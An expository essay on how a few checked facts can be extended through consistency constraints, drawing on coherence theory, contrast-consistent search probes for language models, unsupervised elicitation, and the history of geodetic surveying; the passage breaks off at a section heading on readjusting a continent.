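# Extending a Few Verified Facts Through Consistency Constraints

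## What does it mean to extend verified facts by consistency?

Extending verified facts by consistency means using a few checked claims, together with known relations between claims, to settle other claims that nobody has checked. Surveyors have long fixed the positions of a few points with great care and computed the rest of the map from measurements between points. A crossword solver does something similar when one certain entry supplies letters for the entries that cross it. Philosophers study the idea in the theory of justification, and computer scientists study it as constraint satisfaction. Researchers who train language models have taken it up because their models now answer questions that people struggle to check. All of them face the question of whether a few checked facts can make a large set of linked answers mostly correct, and what happens to the set when one of the facts or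 links is wrong.

### Four claims about a bridge

Suppose a local historian has four yes-or-no claims about a bridge and the toll house beside it.

- A: the bridge opened before 1900.
- B: the bridge opened in 1900 or later.
- C: the toll house opened in 1900 or later.
- D: the toll house opened before 1900.

She does not know whether any of them is true, but she knows how they are related. A and B differ because exactly one of them must be true, and C and D differ for the same reason. B and C agree, because a guidebook reports that the bridge and the toll house opened in the same year. Each of these is a *relation*, a stated link between claims. A *constraint* is a relation that an acceptable set of answers must satisfy. A hard constraint allows no exceptions, while a set of answers may break a soft constraint with a penalty.

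Four yes-or-no claims, A, B, C and D, allow sixteen sets of answers. The constraint "A and B differ" leaves eight, adding "B and C agree" leaves four, and adding "C and D differ" leaves two. If A is true, then B is false, so C is false, so D is true. If A is false, then B is true, so C is true, so D is false. Each of these two sets is a *consistent assignment*, a full set of answers that satisfies every hard constraint.

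Now the historian goes to the county archive and finds a notice of the bridge's opening, dated 1894. A is true, and it has become an *anchor*, a claim or value that someone has checked independently of the other claims in the set. Web-ranking engineers call anchors seeds, surveyors call them control points, and machine-learning researchers call them labels. Independence matters because "confirming" A by reasoning backwards from a guess about D would have taught her nothing about the bridge. She can now work from A through B and C to D, so one archive visit settles all four questions. This is *propagation*, which means deriving or adjusting unchecked answers from anchors by using the relations between them.

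The assignment she rejected (false, true, true, false) is a *coherent falsehood*, a consistent assignment that is wrong about the world. It satisfies all three relations, so a reader who had the relations but not the archive could not detect the error.

Suppose next that the guidebook is mistaken and the toll house opened in 1905. The correct answers are now true, false, true, false. The historian still has a sound anchor and two relations that cannot fail, and she still derives true, false, false, true. She is right about B, because its link to the anchor does not depend on the guidebook, but wrong about C and D. She still has two consistent assignments and an anchor that picks one of them, so she cannot detect the error from her notes, even though neither assignment is now correct.

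The same reasoning works for a fault anywhere in the chain:

| What is wrong | Which answers come out wrong |
|---|---|
| The anchor, A | A, B, C and D |
| The relation between A and B | B, C and D |
| The relation between B and C | C and D |
| The relation between C and D | D |
| The relations A–B and B–C together | B |

A faulty relation reverses every answer that is linked to the anchor through it. A second fault further along the chain reverses the later answers again, so in the last row C and D are correct by luck and there is only one error.

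*Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) gives problems of this kind a general form. An assignment satisfies a positive constraint ("agree") by accepting both claims or rejecting both, and a negative constraint ("differ") by accepting one and rejecting the other. Each constraint has a weight, and the task is to divide the claims into accepted and rejected so that the total weight of satisfied constraints, W, is as large as possible. If each of the historian's relations has weight 1, both consistent assignments score W = 3, so she can't use the score to choose between them.

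Constraints in this form are soft, so the best division may break some of them. If all the "agree" and "differ" relations can hold at once, following the links finds the answers. If they conflict, some must be broken, and Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that finding the best choice is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in manageable time as the number of claims grows. An exhaustive search over 100 claims would have to check about 1.3 × 10³⁰ divisions. Good approximations exist, including one that guarantees at least 0.878 of the best achievable weight.

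They also classify coherence problems by how much authority the anchors have. A pure coherence problem has no favored claims. In a foundational problem, the favored claims are accepted outright, as the historian accepted the archive notice. In a discriminating problem, the favored claims get priority, but their acceptance still depends on how well they fit with everything else. Enough contrary evidence could then convince the historian that the notice contains a misprint.

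### Proving, finding errors, extending

People who appeal to consistency may mean that it proves answers true, that it helps find errors, or that it extends facts already checked. These are separate claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

Consistency does not prove truth, as the bridge example shows. Philosophers call this problem the alternative systems objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* states that for each coherent system of beliefs there could be others that are equally coherent but incompatible with it, so coherence alone cannot indicate which is true. Thagard and Verbeurgt, who defend coherence as a method of reasoning, accept the point and conclude that truth is "a matter of correspondence, not mere coherence."

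A weaker version, that consistent answers are more likely to be true, is more plausible. The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that when several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, they are probably telling the truth, because each false witness could have told many other stories. But Olsson proved in 2002 that if no single report changes the probability of the story, and the witnesses do not influence one another, then their agreement does not change it either, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Agreement among independent reports can therefore add credibility only if the individual reports already have some.

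Tests on language models match this account. They usually measure self-consistency, which is how often a model gives the same answer when someone repeats or rewords a question. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), the correlation between self-consistency and the correctness of the majority answer was positive in all twelve combinations tested but never above 0.6. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs of four models, all of which were right more often on tasks where their behavior varied little between runs. This pattern did not hold on the hardest tasks, where 52 of the 61 cases of consistent behavior were scored as wrong. Some of those 52 appear to be artifacts of the scoring, but the paper attributes about 70% to agents that had confidently committed to a wrong answer.

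For a supervisor, the more useful figure is how often wrong answers are consistent. In the financial questions of *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), 60% of incorrect answers reached a consistency of 0.80, a common cut-off for accepting an answer. In 77.7% of those cases, the model gave the identical wrong answer to every rewording. This is partly because rewordings put to one model, unlike Lewis's witnesses, are not independent, since a single mistaken belief can produce the same answer to all of them.

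People can also be consistently wrong. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked five annotators to judge which of two blog posts was more likely to have been written by a man. The annotators never contradicted themselves by ranking a pair both ways, but they were right on only 60% of the test questions, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The claim that consistency helps to find errors is on much firmer ground. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) states the method as a rule:

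$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots) \implies Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \ldots)$$

Here the *x*'s are questions and *f(x)* is the model's answer to each. If the questions satisfy the relation P, the answers must satisfy the relation Q. If they don't, at least one answer is wrong, and the checker can detect this without knowing the right answer to any question. The paper describes the method as favoring soundness over completeness, meaning that every violation is a real error but many errors produce no violation.

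In the bridge example, a model that makes more mistakes can fail fewer checks. When the guidebook is right, the correct answers to A, B, C and D are true, false, false, true. A model that answers true, true, false, true is wrong only about B but fails two of the three checks, while one that answers false, true, true, false is wrong about all four and passes every check. The first model's failures also don't prove that its answer to B is wrong, because reversing A, C and D together would repair both failures, just as reversing B would. Blaming B makes sense only if we assume that errors are few and scattered.

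Training may be vulnerable to coherent errors in the same way. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) conjectures that a model can filter out false answers that follow no pattern, because they are hard to predict, but would not filter out a coherent false system. The paper offers this conjecture only as motivation, and reports that both of its attempts to establish the mechanism measured something else.

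Extending checked facts leads to a different, conditional kind of claim, that the derived answers are right if the anchor and the relations are right. The historian's answer to D depends on the archive notice and three relations. The archive supplied the information, and the historian used consistency to extend it from A to D.

### Why checked answers are scarce

Extending verified facts matters now because checked answers are hardest to get where models are most capable. Wen and colleagues write that high-quality human supervision is difficult or impossible to get for models with superhuman abilities, and that models trained on flawed supervision can learn to copy people's mistakes or exploit the flaws. Cost limits supervision well before human ability does. In *ProofVerifier* (2026), a project to train models that judge mathematical proofs, having experts mark every proof was too expensive,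 so the project collected five verdicts on each proof from three language models, kept only the proofs on which all five agreed, and had people audit the results one subset at a time. In the subsets that passed, the labels matched human judgment 94.3% of the time on average.

That audit also uses a few human checks to assess many answers, but it does so by sampling. It estimates how many labels in a slice are right without identifying which ones. A relation between answers can help determine whether a particular answer is right, and it is often much easier to verify than the answer itself. A supervisor who cannot solve a mathematics problem can still see that two proposed solutions end in different numbers, so they cannot both be correct. Wen and colleagues use this rule in a method that trains models without any checked answers.

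*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods with no external checks are most useful where nobody has correct answers to test them against, so an inadequate method may show no sign of trouble until it fails badly. An anchor allows at least one of the model's answers to be checked against a verified fact.

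### What decides the outcome

Whether a few anchors make the whole set mostly correct depends on four quantities.

The reliability of the anchors comes first, because every other conclusion depends on it. If the archive notice is misdated, the historian gets all four answers wrong and is more confident in them than she was before her trip. A claim is called an anchor because of how someone checked it, and that check can still be wrong.

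The reliability of the relations is easier to overlook. Two of the historian's relations hold because of what the words mean, and the third holds only if a guidebook is right. All three look alike when written down as "agree" or "differ". Most large sets of claims contain both kinds, and the relations that connect different subjects tend to be the kind that depends on a source being right.

The reliability of the extended answers also depends on how the relations are connected. In the historian's chain, D depends on three relations and B on one. If she had checked B instead of A, no claim would have been more than two relations from the anchor. If B, C and D had each been tied directly to A, a faulty relation would have spoiled only one answer. Extra relations that close the chain into a loop can reveal a fault, since the last link may contradict the others. An anchor doesn't help with claims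 that no path of relations connects to it. Wen and colleagues give an example with two such unconnected pairs: "lying is more harmless than honesty" and its reverse, and "hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code" and its reverse. The claims in each pair must differ in truth value, but no logical relation connects the pairs, so checking a claim about lying doesn't settle the claims about unit tests. Their method connects the pairs through the language model's own sense of what "harmless" means, which is also a relation, but nobody has certified that it is reliable.

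The last quantity is the number of consistent assignments. It was two for the bridge, and it is four for the claims about lying and unit tests, where a single check leaves two. The number of checks needed to leave only one assignment depends on the structure of the set and on how much each relation excludes. When the relation is "differ," checking one claim settles the other whether the first turns out true or false. "Cannot both be true" is weaker because both claims could be false. If a supervisor has five conflicting solutions to one problem, confirming one settles all five, but refuting one leaves four unsettled. If no consistent assignment remains, some anchor or relation must be wrong. If one remains, the anchors and relations determine every answer, even when an anchor is wrong, as it was when the historian's guidebook had the wrong year.

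## Why does consistency need any verified facts at all?

The historian's three relations fitted two opposite sets of answers equally well, and only the archive notice distinguished between them. Adding more claims and relations would not have removed the need for the notice, because of the form her relations take. Independent witnesses who all tell the same story seem to be an exception, and probability theory shows how much evidence their agreement provides.

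### Swapping true and false

If 1 means true and 0 means false, then "A and B agree" means A = B, and "A and B differ" means A = 1 − B. Reversing every answer changes each *x* to 1 − *x*. If A equalled B before, 1 − A equals 1 − B now, and if A and B differed before, they still differ. Every relation of either kind still holds after the reversal, so even with a thousand claims and a hundred thousand such relations, the historian could not distinguish a consistent assignment from its reverse. A change to all the answers at once that leaves every relation satisfied is called a *symmetry*. A surveyor's map drawn only from measured angles has different symmetries, because it stays consistent when someone enlarges it or slides it across the page.

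Some relations don't hold when every answer is reversed. If A is false and B is true, "A implies B" holds, but reversing both answers breaks it. Even so, "A implies B" permits three of the four possible pairs of answers, so it can't determine which pair is correct. Relations do sometimes force an answer by themselves. If a guidebook reports that A implies B, and a newspaper reports that A implies the opposite of B, then A must be false. But that conclusion rests on information about the world from the guidebook and the newspaper, so it is only as reliable as those sources.

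### A truth probe that cannot tell yes from no

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find out what a language model knows by using consistency alone. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a *probe* for truth without any labels. A probe is a small formula that reads some property off the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces from each text.

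The method takes a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". It records the model's activations for both texts. It then subtracts the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe does not simply detect the last word. The probe gives each text a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true. If *p*⁺ is the number for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ the number for the "No" text, training makes the following loss as small as possible on average:

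$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The first term penalizes a pair of probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe that output 0.5 for everything would satisfy this term perfectly, so the second term penalizes the pair unless at least one probability is near zero. To answer a question, CCS averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ and checks whether the result is above 0.5.

Reversing the sign of every weight in the formula negates the probe, so that it gives 1 − *p* wherever it gave *p*. The first term becomes [(1 − *p*⁺) − *p*⁻]², which equals the original term. The second becomes min{1 − *p*⁺, 1 − *p*⁻}². When the pair adds up to 1, 1 − *p*⁺ is *p*⁻ and 1 − *p*⁻ is *p*⁺, so this term doesn't change either. For the question about cats, a probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No" has a loss of 0.01. Its negation gives 0.1 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No", which favors the wrong answer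 that cats are not mammals, and it also has a loss of 0.01.

A pair and its negation have exactly the same loss only when the pair adds up to 1. A pair of 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.05, while its negation, 0.1 and 0.8, has a loss of 0.02. This difference favors low numbers whichever answer is right, so it carries no information about truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) calls it an unmotivated bias and uses a corrected loss that removes it.

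Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the loss doesn't determine which side means "Yes". In their tests, they scored the probe's answers both ways and kept the higher accuracy. Scored this way, CCS averaged 71.2% across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels.

The missing information is a single choice between two orientations, and a few verified answers are usually enough to make it correctly. A probe that is right on 71% of questions in one orientation is right on 29% in the other. If a supervisor checks one question at random and keeps the orientation that got it right, she will keep the better one 71% of the time. If she checks five and goes with the majority, she will keep it about 85% of the time. But those answers have to come from outside the method, and later tests have continued to use true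 labels to choose the orientation. Farquhar and colleagues choose it by its accuracy, a step they call truth-disambiguation. Canavan and colleagues, in 2026, chose the one with the higher AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so calculating it also requires knowing which statements are true.

Burns and colleagues describe a way, in principle, to tell which side of the probe is the true side without labels. Suppose the probe puts two statements on opposite sides. One must be true and the other false, so the combined statement "both are true" must be false, and whichever side the probe puts it on is the false side. This relation no longer holds if the true and false labels are swapped. The method relies on the model evaluating the combined statement properly and on the probe having found truth in the first place.

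The second assumption is weaker, because the probe may have found what some character in the text believes instead of the truth. A character who believes one statement and rejects the other will also reject the combination, so the test will correctly identify the side the character takes to be true, even if the character is wrong about everything. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this problem is general, because any feature that represents an agent's beliefs will tend to satisfy the consistency properties of knowledge.

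They also prove that the CCS loss leaves much more than the orientation undetermined. A probe has zero loss if it gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" when a question has some property, such as an even number of letters, and the reverse when it doesn't. Any yes-no property works, because each pair adds up to 1 and contains a zero, which makes both terms of the loss zero. For 20 questions, all 1,048,576 possible patterns of answers have zero loss, but only one is entirely correct. The theorem shows that such probes exist in principle, but it doesn't show that a probe as simple as the one in CCS can express them or that training would find them. In practice, the result depends on which feature stands out most in the activations. That is often truth, which is why CCS beat the models' own answers, but Farquhar and colleagues could also make the probes follow a random word added to the text.

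The training method of Wen and colleagues relies on the model's own understanding of words such as "harmless" to tell the correct labels from the swapped ones. Its rule that "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A" is also satisfied by a reversed ranking, so the model's sense of "better" has to determine which ranking is right. To show the limits of this, Wen and colleagues built a set of paired poems in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as better. The model had no way of knowing about this preference, and the method did no better than random guessing.

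### What agreement among witnesses adds

C. I. Lewis's witnesses seem to escape the symmetry, because a false witness has many stories to choose from and a truthful witness has only one. To see what their agreement is worth, let A be the story and let E be a witness's report of it. The report's *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the report if the story is true divided by its probability if the story is false:

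$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid \neg A)}$$

A ratio of 1.5 belongs to a witness who is one and a half times as likely to tell this story when it is true. If the witnesses are independent once we fix whether the story is true, Bayes's theorem lets us multiply the odds in favor of the story by each witness's ratio in turn. Starting from a probability of 50%, which is odds of 1, five agreeing reports have these effects:

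| The five witnesses | Combined ratio | Probability of the story |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each with ratio 1.5 | 7.6 | 88% |
| Independent, each with ratio 1 | 1 | 50% |
| One with ratio 1.5 and four who copy him | 1.5 | 60% |
| Independent, each with ratio 2/3 | 0.13 | 12% |

The reports agree perfectly in all four cases, so agreement can't explain why their results differ. Witnesses who are each slightly better than useless become persuasive together, agreement among useless witnesses adds no evidence, copies of a report count only once, and agreement among witnesses who tend to be wrong makes the story less likely.

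The second row of the table is the theorem that Olsson proved in 2002. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the first, less general argument for it to Michael Huemer in 1997. The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the witnesses are independent, so P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A), and likewise if A is false. The second is that neither witness is individually credible, so P(A | E₁) = P(A), and the same for E₂. Each report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1. Because the witnesses are independent, these ratios can be multiplied, and their product is also 1, so P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A).

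This proof was directed against Laurence BonJour, who had used Lewis's example in 1985 to defend a pure coherence theory. BonJour held that once enough independent witnesses agree, truth-telling becomes "the only available explanation of their agreement", even if no witness had any credibility beforehand. Lewis had denied this, holding that the witnesses need some initial credibility.

A larger set of stories shows why BonJour's view is tempting. Suppose there are 100 possible stories, all equally likely at first, and each witness has a 10% chance of reporting the truth and otherwise picks one of the 100 at random. One report raises the probability of the story from 1% to 11%, two agreeing reports raise it to 60%, and three raise it to 95%. This is the effect Lewis described, and it is strong even though each witness is usually guessing. If the 10% chance is reduced to zero, the probability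 that five witnesses all tell the same story is one in 100 million. But their agreement is equally improbable whether or not the story is true, so the story's probability stays at 1% even if they do agree.

Two later, stronger results address a different question, whether a more coherent set of reports is at least more likely to be true when the witnesses are independent and have some credibility. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003 and Olsson in 2005 proved that no numerical measure of coherence guarantees this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Bovens and Hartmann constructed two sets of three claims, and the more probable set depends on how reliable the witnesses are, so any fixed ranking by coherence must be wrong at some level of reliability. Olsson considered two witnesses who give the same report and varied how probable that report was beforehand.

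Tomoji Shogenji's well-known measure of coherence illustrates the difficulty. For two witnesses who tell the same story, it equals 1/P(A), where P(A) is the story's prior probability, so agreement on a less likely story counts as more coherent. If each witness has a ratio of 1.5, agreement on a story with a prior of 50% has a coherence of 2 and leaves the story 69% likely, while agreement on a story with a prior of 10% has a coherence of 10 and leaves it only 20% likely. These theorems show that higher coherence doesn't guarantee higher probability, but the two may still be loosely connected. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, higher coherence usually came with higher probability for almost all the established measures.

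### The coherentist reply

Huemer later decided that his 1997 refutation was mistaken. In *Weak Bayesian coherentism* (2007), he argues that coherentists can reject the assumptions behind the theorems, and he derives a general condition under which two sources with no individual credibility can still raise the probability of what they agree on. He mainly objects to how the theorems define independence. Witnesses who have no contact with each other can still fail the definition, because we may be unsure whether they are truthful.

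Suppose, in the example of the 100 stories, that there is a 1% chance that the witnesses are all truthful, and that otherwise each picks one of the 99 false stories at random, without consulting the others. A single report leaves the probability of the story it tells at 1%. A second witness telling the same story raises it to 50%, and a third raises it to 99%. No report has any credibility on its own and no witness has influenced another, yet the agreement of three is nearly conclusive. The theorem doesn't apply because its independence condition fails. If the story is true, the first report shows that the witnesses are truthful, which makes the second report more predictable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Olsson observed that Lewis's notion of independence was weaker than the one in the proof, and that it allows agreement to help in this way.

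Huemer is right that the theorem does not refute every version of the coherence theory. But his example depends on a fact that we could not learn from the witnesses' agreement: liars spread their answers over 99 different falsehoods. If the liars all tell the same false story, the probability stays at 1% however many witnesses agree. Agreement is also no evidence of truth when only two stories are possible. Suppose the witnesses are either all truthful or all lying, with equal chances, and the question is whether the bridge opened before 1900. Liars can then give only one answer, so they agree just as truthful witnesses do, and the probability stays at 50%. The CCS probe has the same problem, because its answers might all be right or all be reversed.

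Huemer's later proposal, from 2011, gives a witness some credibility of her own on the usual definition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, independence now means that, given the first report, the second is more likely if the story is true than if it is false. A report lacks credibility if it leaves the story's probability unchanged when the other witness fails to back it up. But before anyone knows what the second witness will say, the story's probability given one report is an average of its probabilities with and without backing. If the story is 50% likely without backing and 80% likely with it, and backing is as likely as not, one report already raises the probability from 50% to 65%.

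Other defenders of coherence reject the probabilistic framework. Ted Poston argues that the refutation of BonJour is an artefact of that framework and doesn't apply to Thagard's theory, which scores claims by how well they explain one another. But Thagard's theory treats observations as somewhat acceptable on their own, so it doesn't test coherence without outside support. BonJour gradually moved away from his original position.

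### Clues and crossing entries

Susan Haack compares justification to solving a crossword, where the clues stand for experience and the crossing entries stand for the support that beliefs give each other. Suppose a three-letter entry has the clue "household pet", and the solver can think of CAT and DOG. A four-letter entry that starts in the same square has the clue "young horse", for which she can think of COLT and FOAL. Neither clue settles its own entry, but the only pair with the same first letter is CAT and COLT. Without the clues, the two words would still have to start with the same letter, but DOG and DUST would fit just as well. The solver therefore needs the clues to connect the grid to the setter's solution, and she uses the crossings to narrow down the candidates that the clues allow.

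The solver had no certain entry to start from, but two inconclusive clues were enough because the crossing let each one limit the other. Five witnesses with a ratio of 1.5 reached 88% in the same way. Consistency therefore needs some outside evidence, but that evidence can be inconclusive. Philosophers call this view *weak foundationalism*, which holds that coherence can't justify beliefs from nothing but can strengthen beliefs that already have some support, however slight.

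In *Why Coherence Is Not Enough*, James Van Cleve agrees that coherence needs initially credible inputs, but argues that "however slight" is too generous and that they need more credibility than weak foundationalists suppose. He calls this position *moderate foundationalism*. The arithmetic of witnesses suggests one practical reason to prefer stronger inputs. One careful check with a likelihood ratio of 99 raises the probability of a claim from 50% to 99%. With sources that have a ratio of 1.05, the same increase takes 95 of them, each independent of all the others.

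## How did surveyors map a country from a few known points?

Surveyors have worked from a few control points for about four centuries, because measuring the angle, distance or height difference between two hilltops takes much less work than establishing the position of either one. Geodesy, the science of doing this over areas large enough for the Earth's curvature to matter, is therefore the longest practical record of using a few known values to support many relative measurements. Its results can also be checked against satellite positions, which don't depend on the old networks.

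### Triangles

Before electronic instruments, measuring ten kilometers meant laying rods, chains or tapes end to end across the ground, while measuring an angle needed only a clear line of sight. In 1533, Gemma Frisius proposed *triangulation*, in which a surveyor measures one length, the baseline, and calculates the others from angles.

Suppose A and B are the ends of a 10 km baseline, and C is a church tower. At A, the surveyor measures an angle of 60° between B and the tower. At B, she measures 70° between A and the tower. The angles of a flat triangle add up to 180°, so the angle at the tower is 50°. The sine rule states that each side of a triangle is proportional to the sine of the angle opposite it:

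$$\frac{BC}{\sin 60^\circ} = \frac{AC}{\sin 70^\circ} = \frac{10}{\sin 50^\circ}$$

This makes BC 11.31 km and AC 12.27 km, although nobody has measured either on the ground. Either side can be the baseline of another triangle, so a chain of triangles can cross a country. In 1615, Willebrord Snell used a chain of 33 triangles to compute the distance from Alkmaar to Breda in the Netherlands, about 116 km, and his result was 3.5% too short.

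If the baseline is really 10.1 km, the true sides are 11.42 and 12.39 km. Every distance in the chain is off by the same 1%, though the angles are still correct. The surveyor could climb the tower and measure the third angle, but finding 50° there would only support her other two angles. To catch an error in the baseline, she has to measure another length somewhere in the chain. That second measurement also limits the small errors that build up from one triangle to the next.

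### What the measurements leave open

The baseline sets the size of the map. The surveyor still has to choose its position and orientation, because the angles and distances between its points don't determine them. In geodesy, the *datum defect* is the number of quantities that the measurements leave undetermined. A datum is the set of fixed values and conventions that ties coordinates to the Earth.

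A triangle shows how to count the quantities that measurements leave undetermined. Its three corners have six coordinates on a flat map. Measuring all three angles gives only two independent facts, because the third angle follows from the other two, so four quantities remain undetermined. Measuring the three distances gives three independent facts and leaves three. For heights, the corners have three unknowns and two independent differences, which leaves one. Adding more points doesn't change how many quantities remain in each case, provided there are enough measurements to hold the network together.

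| What the surveyor measures | Changes that leave every measurement satisfied | Datum defect | Anchors that are just enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angles on a flat map | Sliding east or north, turning, resizing | 4 | The positions of two points |
| Distances on a flat map | Sliding east or north, turning | 3 | The position of one point and the direction to another |
| Height differences | Raising or lowering everything | 1 | The height of one point |

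These changes are symmetries, like swapping true and false, but they are continuous, so the surveyor has infinitely many consistent maps. Distances alone also fit a mirror image of the map. Choosing between the map and its mirror image is a single yes-or-no choice, like the orientation of the CCS probe, and geodesists don't count it as part of the defect.

The anchors can be of different kinds and in different places. A surveyor can take a position from one station, a direction from star observations at a second and a length from a baseline at a third. Using more anchors than necessary provides a check but also risks a conflict. For example, fixing the positions of two points in a distance network supplies four numbers when only three are needed. The extra information is the distance between the two points. If the measured distances imply a different value, the surveyor has to adjust either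 the measurements or the fixed positions.

### Dividing up a disagreement

Real measurements never agree exactly, so surveyors need a rule for adjusting them. In leveling, for example, a surveyor sets up a horizontal telescope between two upright graduated staffs and subtracts one reading from the other to get a height difference. She measures from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, and gets +5.00, +3.00 and −7.94 m.

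This route is a *cycle*, a chain of relations that returns to where it started, so the three height differences should add up to zero. They add up to 0.06 m instead, and this discrepancy around a cycle is called the *misclosure*. She can detect it because she has *redundancy*, meaning more relations than she needs to compute the unknowns. With only two differences, she could have computed the heights of B and C but couldn't have detected an error.

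No set of heights fits all three measurements, so she treats them as soft constraints. The difference between a measured relation and its value after adjustment is its *residual*, *r*. The residuals must add up to the misclosure, *m*, and *least-squares adjustment* chooses the ones that make this sum as small as possible:

$$S = w_1 r_1^2 + w_2 r_2^2 + w_3 r_3^2, \qquad r_1 + r_2 + r_3 = m$$

Each weight *w* reflects how far the surveyor trusts that measurement. To find the minimum, suppose she shifts a tiny amount ε of the residual from leg 1 to leg 2. The sum changes by about 2ε(*w*₂*r*₂ − *w*₁*r*₁). If this were anything but zero, a shift in one direction or the other would reduce the sum, so at the minimum *w* times *r* must be the same for every leg. Each residual is then proportional to 1/*w*:

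$$r_i = m \cdot \frac{1/w_i}{1/w_1 + 1/w_2 + 1/w_3}$$

The usual weight is 1/σ², where σ is the typical size of the error in that measurement. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the probability density of a set of residuals is proportional to $e^{-S/2}$, so the heights that give the smallest *S* are the ones that make the measurements most probable.

With equal weights, each leg takes a third of the misclosure, or 0.02 m. The adjusted differences are +4.98, +2.98 and −7.96 m, which add up to zero. If A is at 100 m, B is at 104.98 m and C is at 107.96 m. If the last leg is four times as long as each of the others, and the variance σ² is proportional to length, the residuals are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04 m, and the heights become 104.99 and 107.98 m. These are reasonable estimates when small errors affect every leg. If a single misreading caused the entire 0.06 m, the adjustment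 spreads part of that error to the two good measurements.

Suppose that A is really at 101 m. B is then at 105.98 m and C at 108.96 m, but the differences in height don't change, so all three residuals are still 0.02 m. A surveyor who used 100 m for A would have every height wrong by 1 m, and she couldn't detect the error from the residuals, because small residuals are evidence only that the measurements agree with one another, and the height of A is not one of the measurements.

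In larger networks, surveyors solve for the unknown positions directly. They write the sum of squares in terms of the heights and set its rate of change with respect to each height to zero. For the loop with equal weights, this gives three *normal equations*:

$$2B - A - C = 2.00, \qquad 2C - A - B = 10.94, \qquad 2A - B - C = -12.94$$

Adding all three equations gives 0 = 0, so the third follows from the first two and the system has no unique solution. This is how the datum defect appears in the algebra. Setting A to 100 removes the defect, and the first two equations again give 104.98 and 107.96.

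### One station in Kansas

The early surveys of the United States had separate starting points. xyHt's *Where Theory Meets Practice* reports that by 1879 the Coast Survey had completed a datum for New England, tied to a station called Principio in Maryland. Surveyors then connected it to other survey work through a great arc along the 39th parallel, and in 1901 the country adopted a datum that used Meades Ranch, a station in Kansas, as its reference point. This datum became the North American Datum in 1913, when Canada and Mexico joined.

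When geodesists readjusted the network to produce the North American Datum of 1927 (NAD 27), they kept Meades Ranch at its old latitude and longitude. *North American Datum of 1983* (Schwarz 1989), the US government's account of the next readjustment, traces those values to John Hayford, who had been in charge of the country's geodetic work. Star observations give a station's latitude and longitude relative to the local direction of gravity, which mountains and dense rock deflect. A deflection of one arcsecond, or 1/3600 of a degree, moves the computed position by about 31 m. Hayford compared the positions found from the stars at many stations with those computed through the network, and chose coordinates for Meades Ranch that came close to minimizing the sum of the squared differences.

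The coordinates of the continental map's anchor point were therefore based on many checks that were each inconclusive, like the crossword solver's clues. Once Hayford's successors adopted the point, its coordinates were right by definition, and no ground survey could contradict them.

Fixing the position of one station keeps the map from sliding, but the map can still rotate around that station. To fix the orientation, the 1927 adjustment used *Laplace azimuths*, which are directions relative to north that surveyors observe from the stars and correct for the deflection of gravity. One azimuth would have been enough to orient the map, but using many throughout the network also helped keep distant parts from twisting relative to one another. Measured baselines provided the scale.

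Mahun points out in *Paradigm Shift* that the network had about 25,000 control stations, so adjusting all of it together with the methods of the late 1920s would have meant solving around 50,000 simultaneous equations. William Bowie, head of the geodesy division, devised a way to divide the data into smaller sections.

### Fitting good surveys to old control

The 1927 adjustment corrected a problem that had built up as the network grew. The original datum was set when the network was little more than one line of triangles joining the Atlantic arc to the Pacific one. As crews added new arcs and closed new loops, the Survey kept the old arcs fixed and put the entire misclosure into the new ones. In least-squares terms, this gave the old arcs infinite weight, so their residuals were zero however large their errors. Schwarz quotes a 1930 account by the geodesist Oscar Adams, who complained that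 comparatively short arcs had to take up closures "out of all proportion to their lengths".

A short line of levels shows what this does to accurate work. Suppose two old marks, P and Q, have published heights of 100.00 and 110.30 m, but Q is really at 110.00 m. A new crew sets a mark, R, between them and measures +4.00 m from P to R and +6.00 m from R to Q, both exactly right. If the office holds P and Q at their published heights, it has to add 0.30 m to the measured rises. Splitting this equally puts R at 104.15 m, 15 cm too high. The office then publishes R, and the next crew uses it as control. If the office had held only P, R would have been correct, and the 0.30 m discrepancy at Q would have been obvious.

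By the 1960s, NAD 27 had the same trouble as its predecessor. Schwarz attributes this partly to the sparse data of 1927 and partly to the way the network had grown since. Surveyors who bought accurate electronic distance-measuring equipment found discrepancies with the control network that they could not explain. Missile ranges and satellite tracking systems needed their own independent surveys, and geodesists found it increasingly hard to fit new city surveys into the existing system. The new instruments exposed the network's distortions because they measured the distances between points much more accurately than the control points had been positioned.

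### Readjusting a continent

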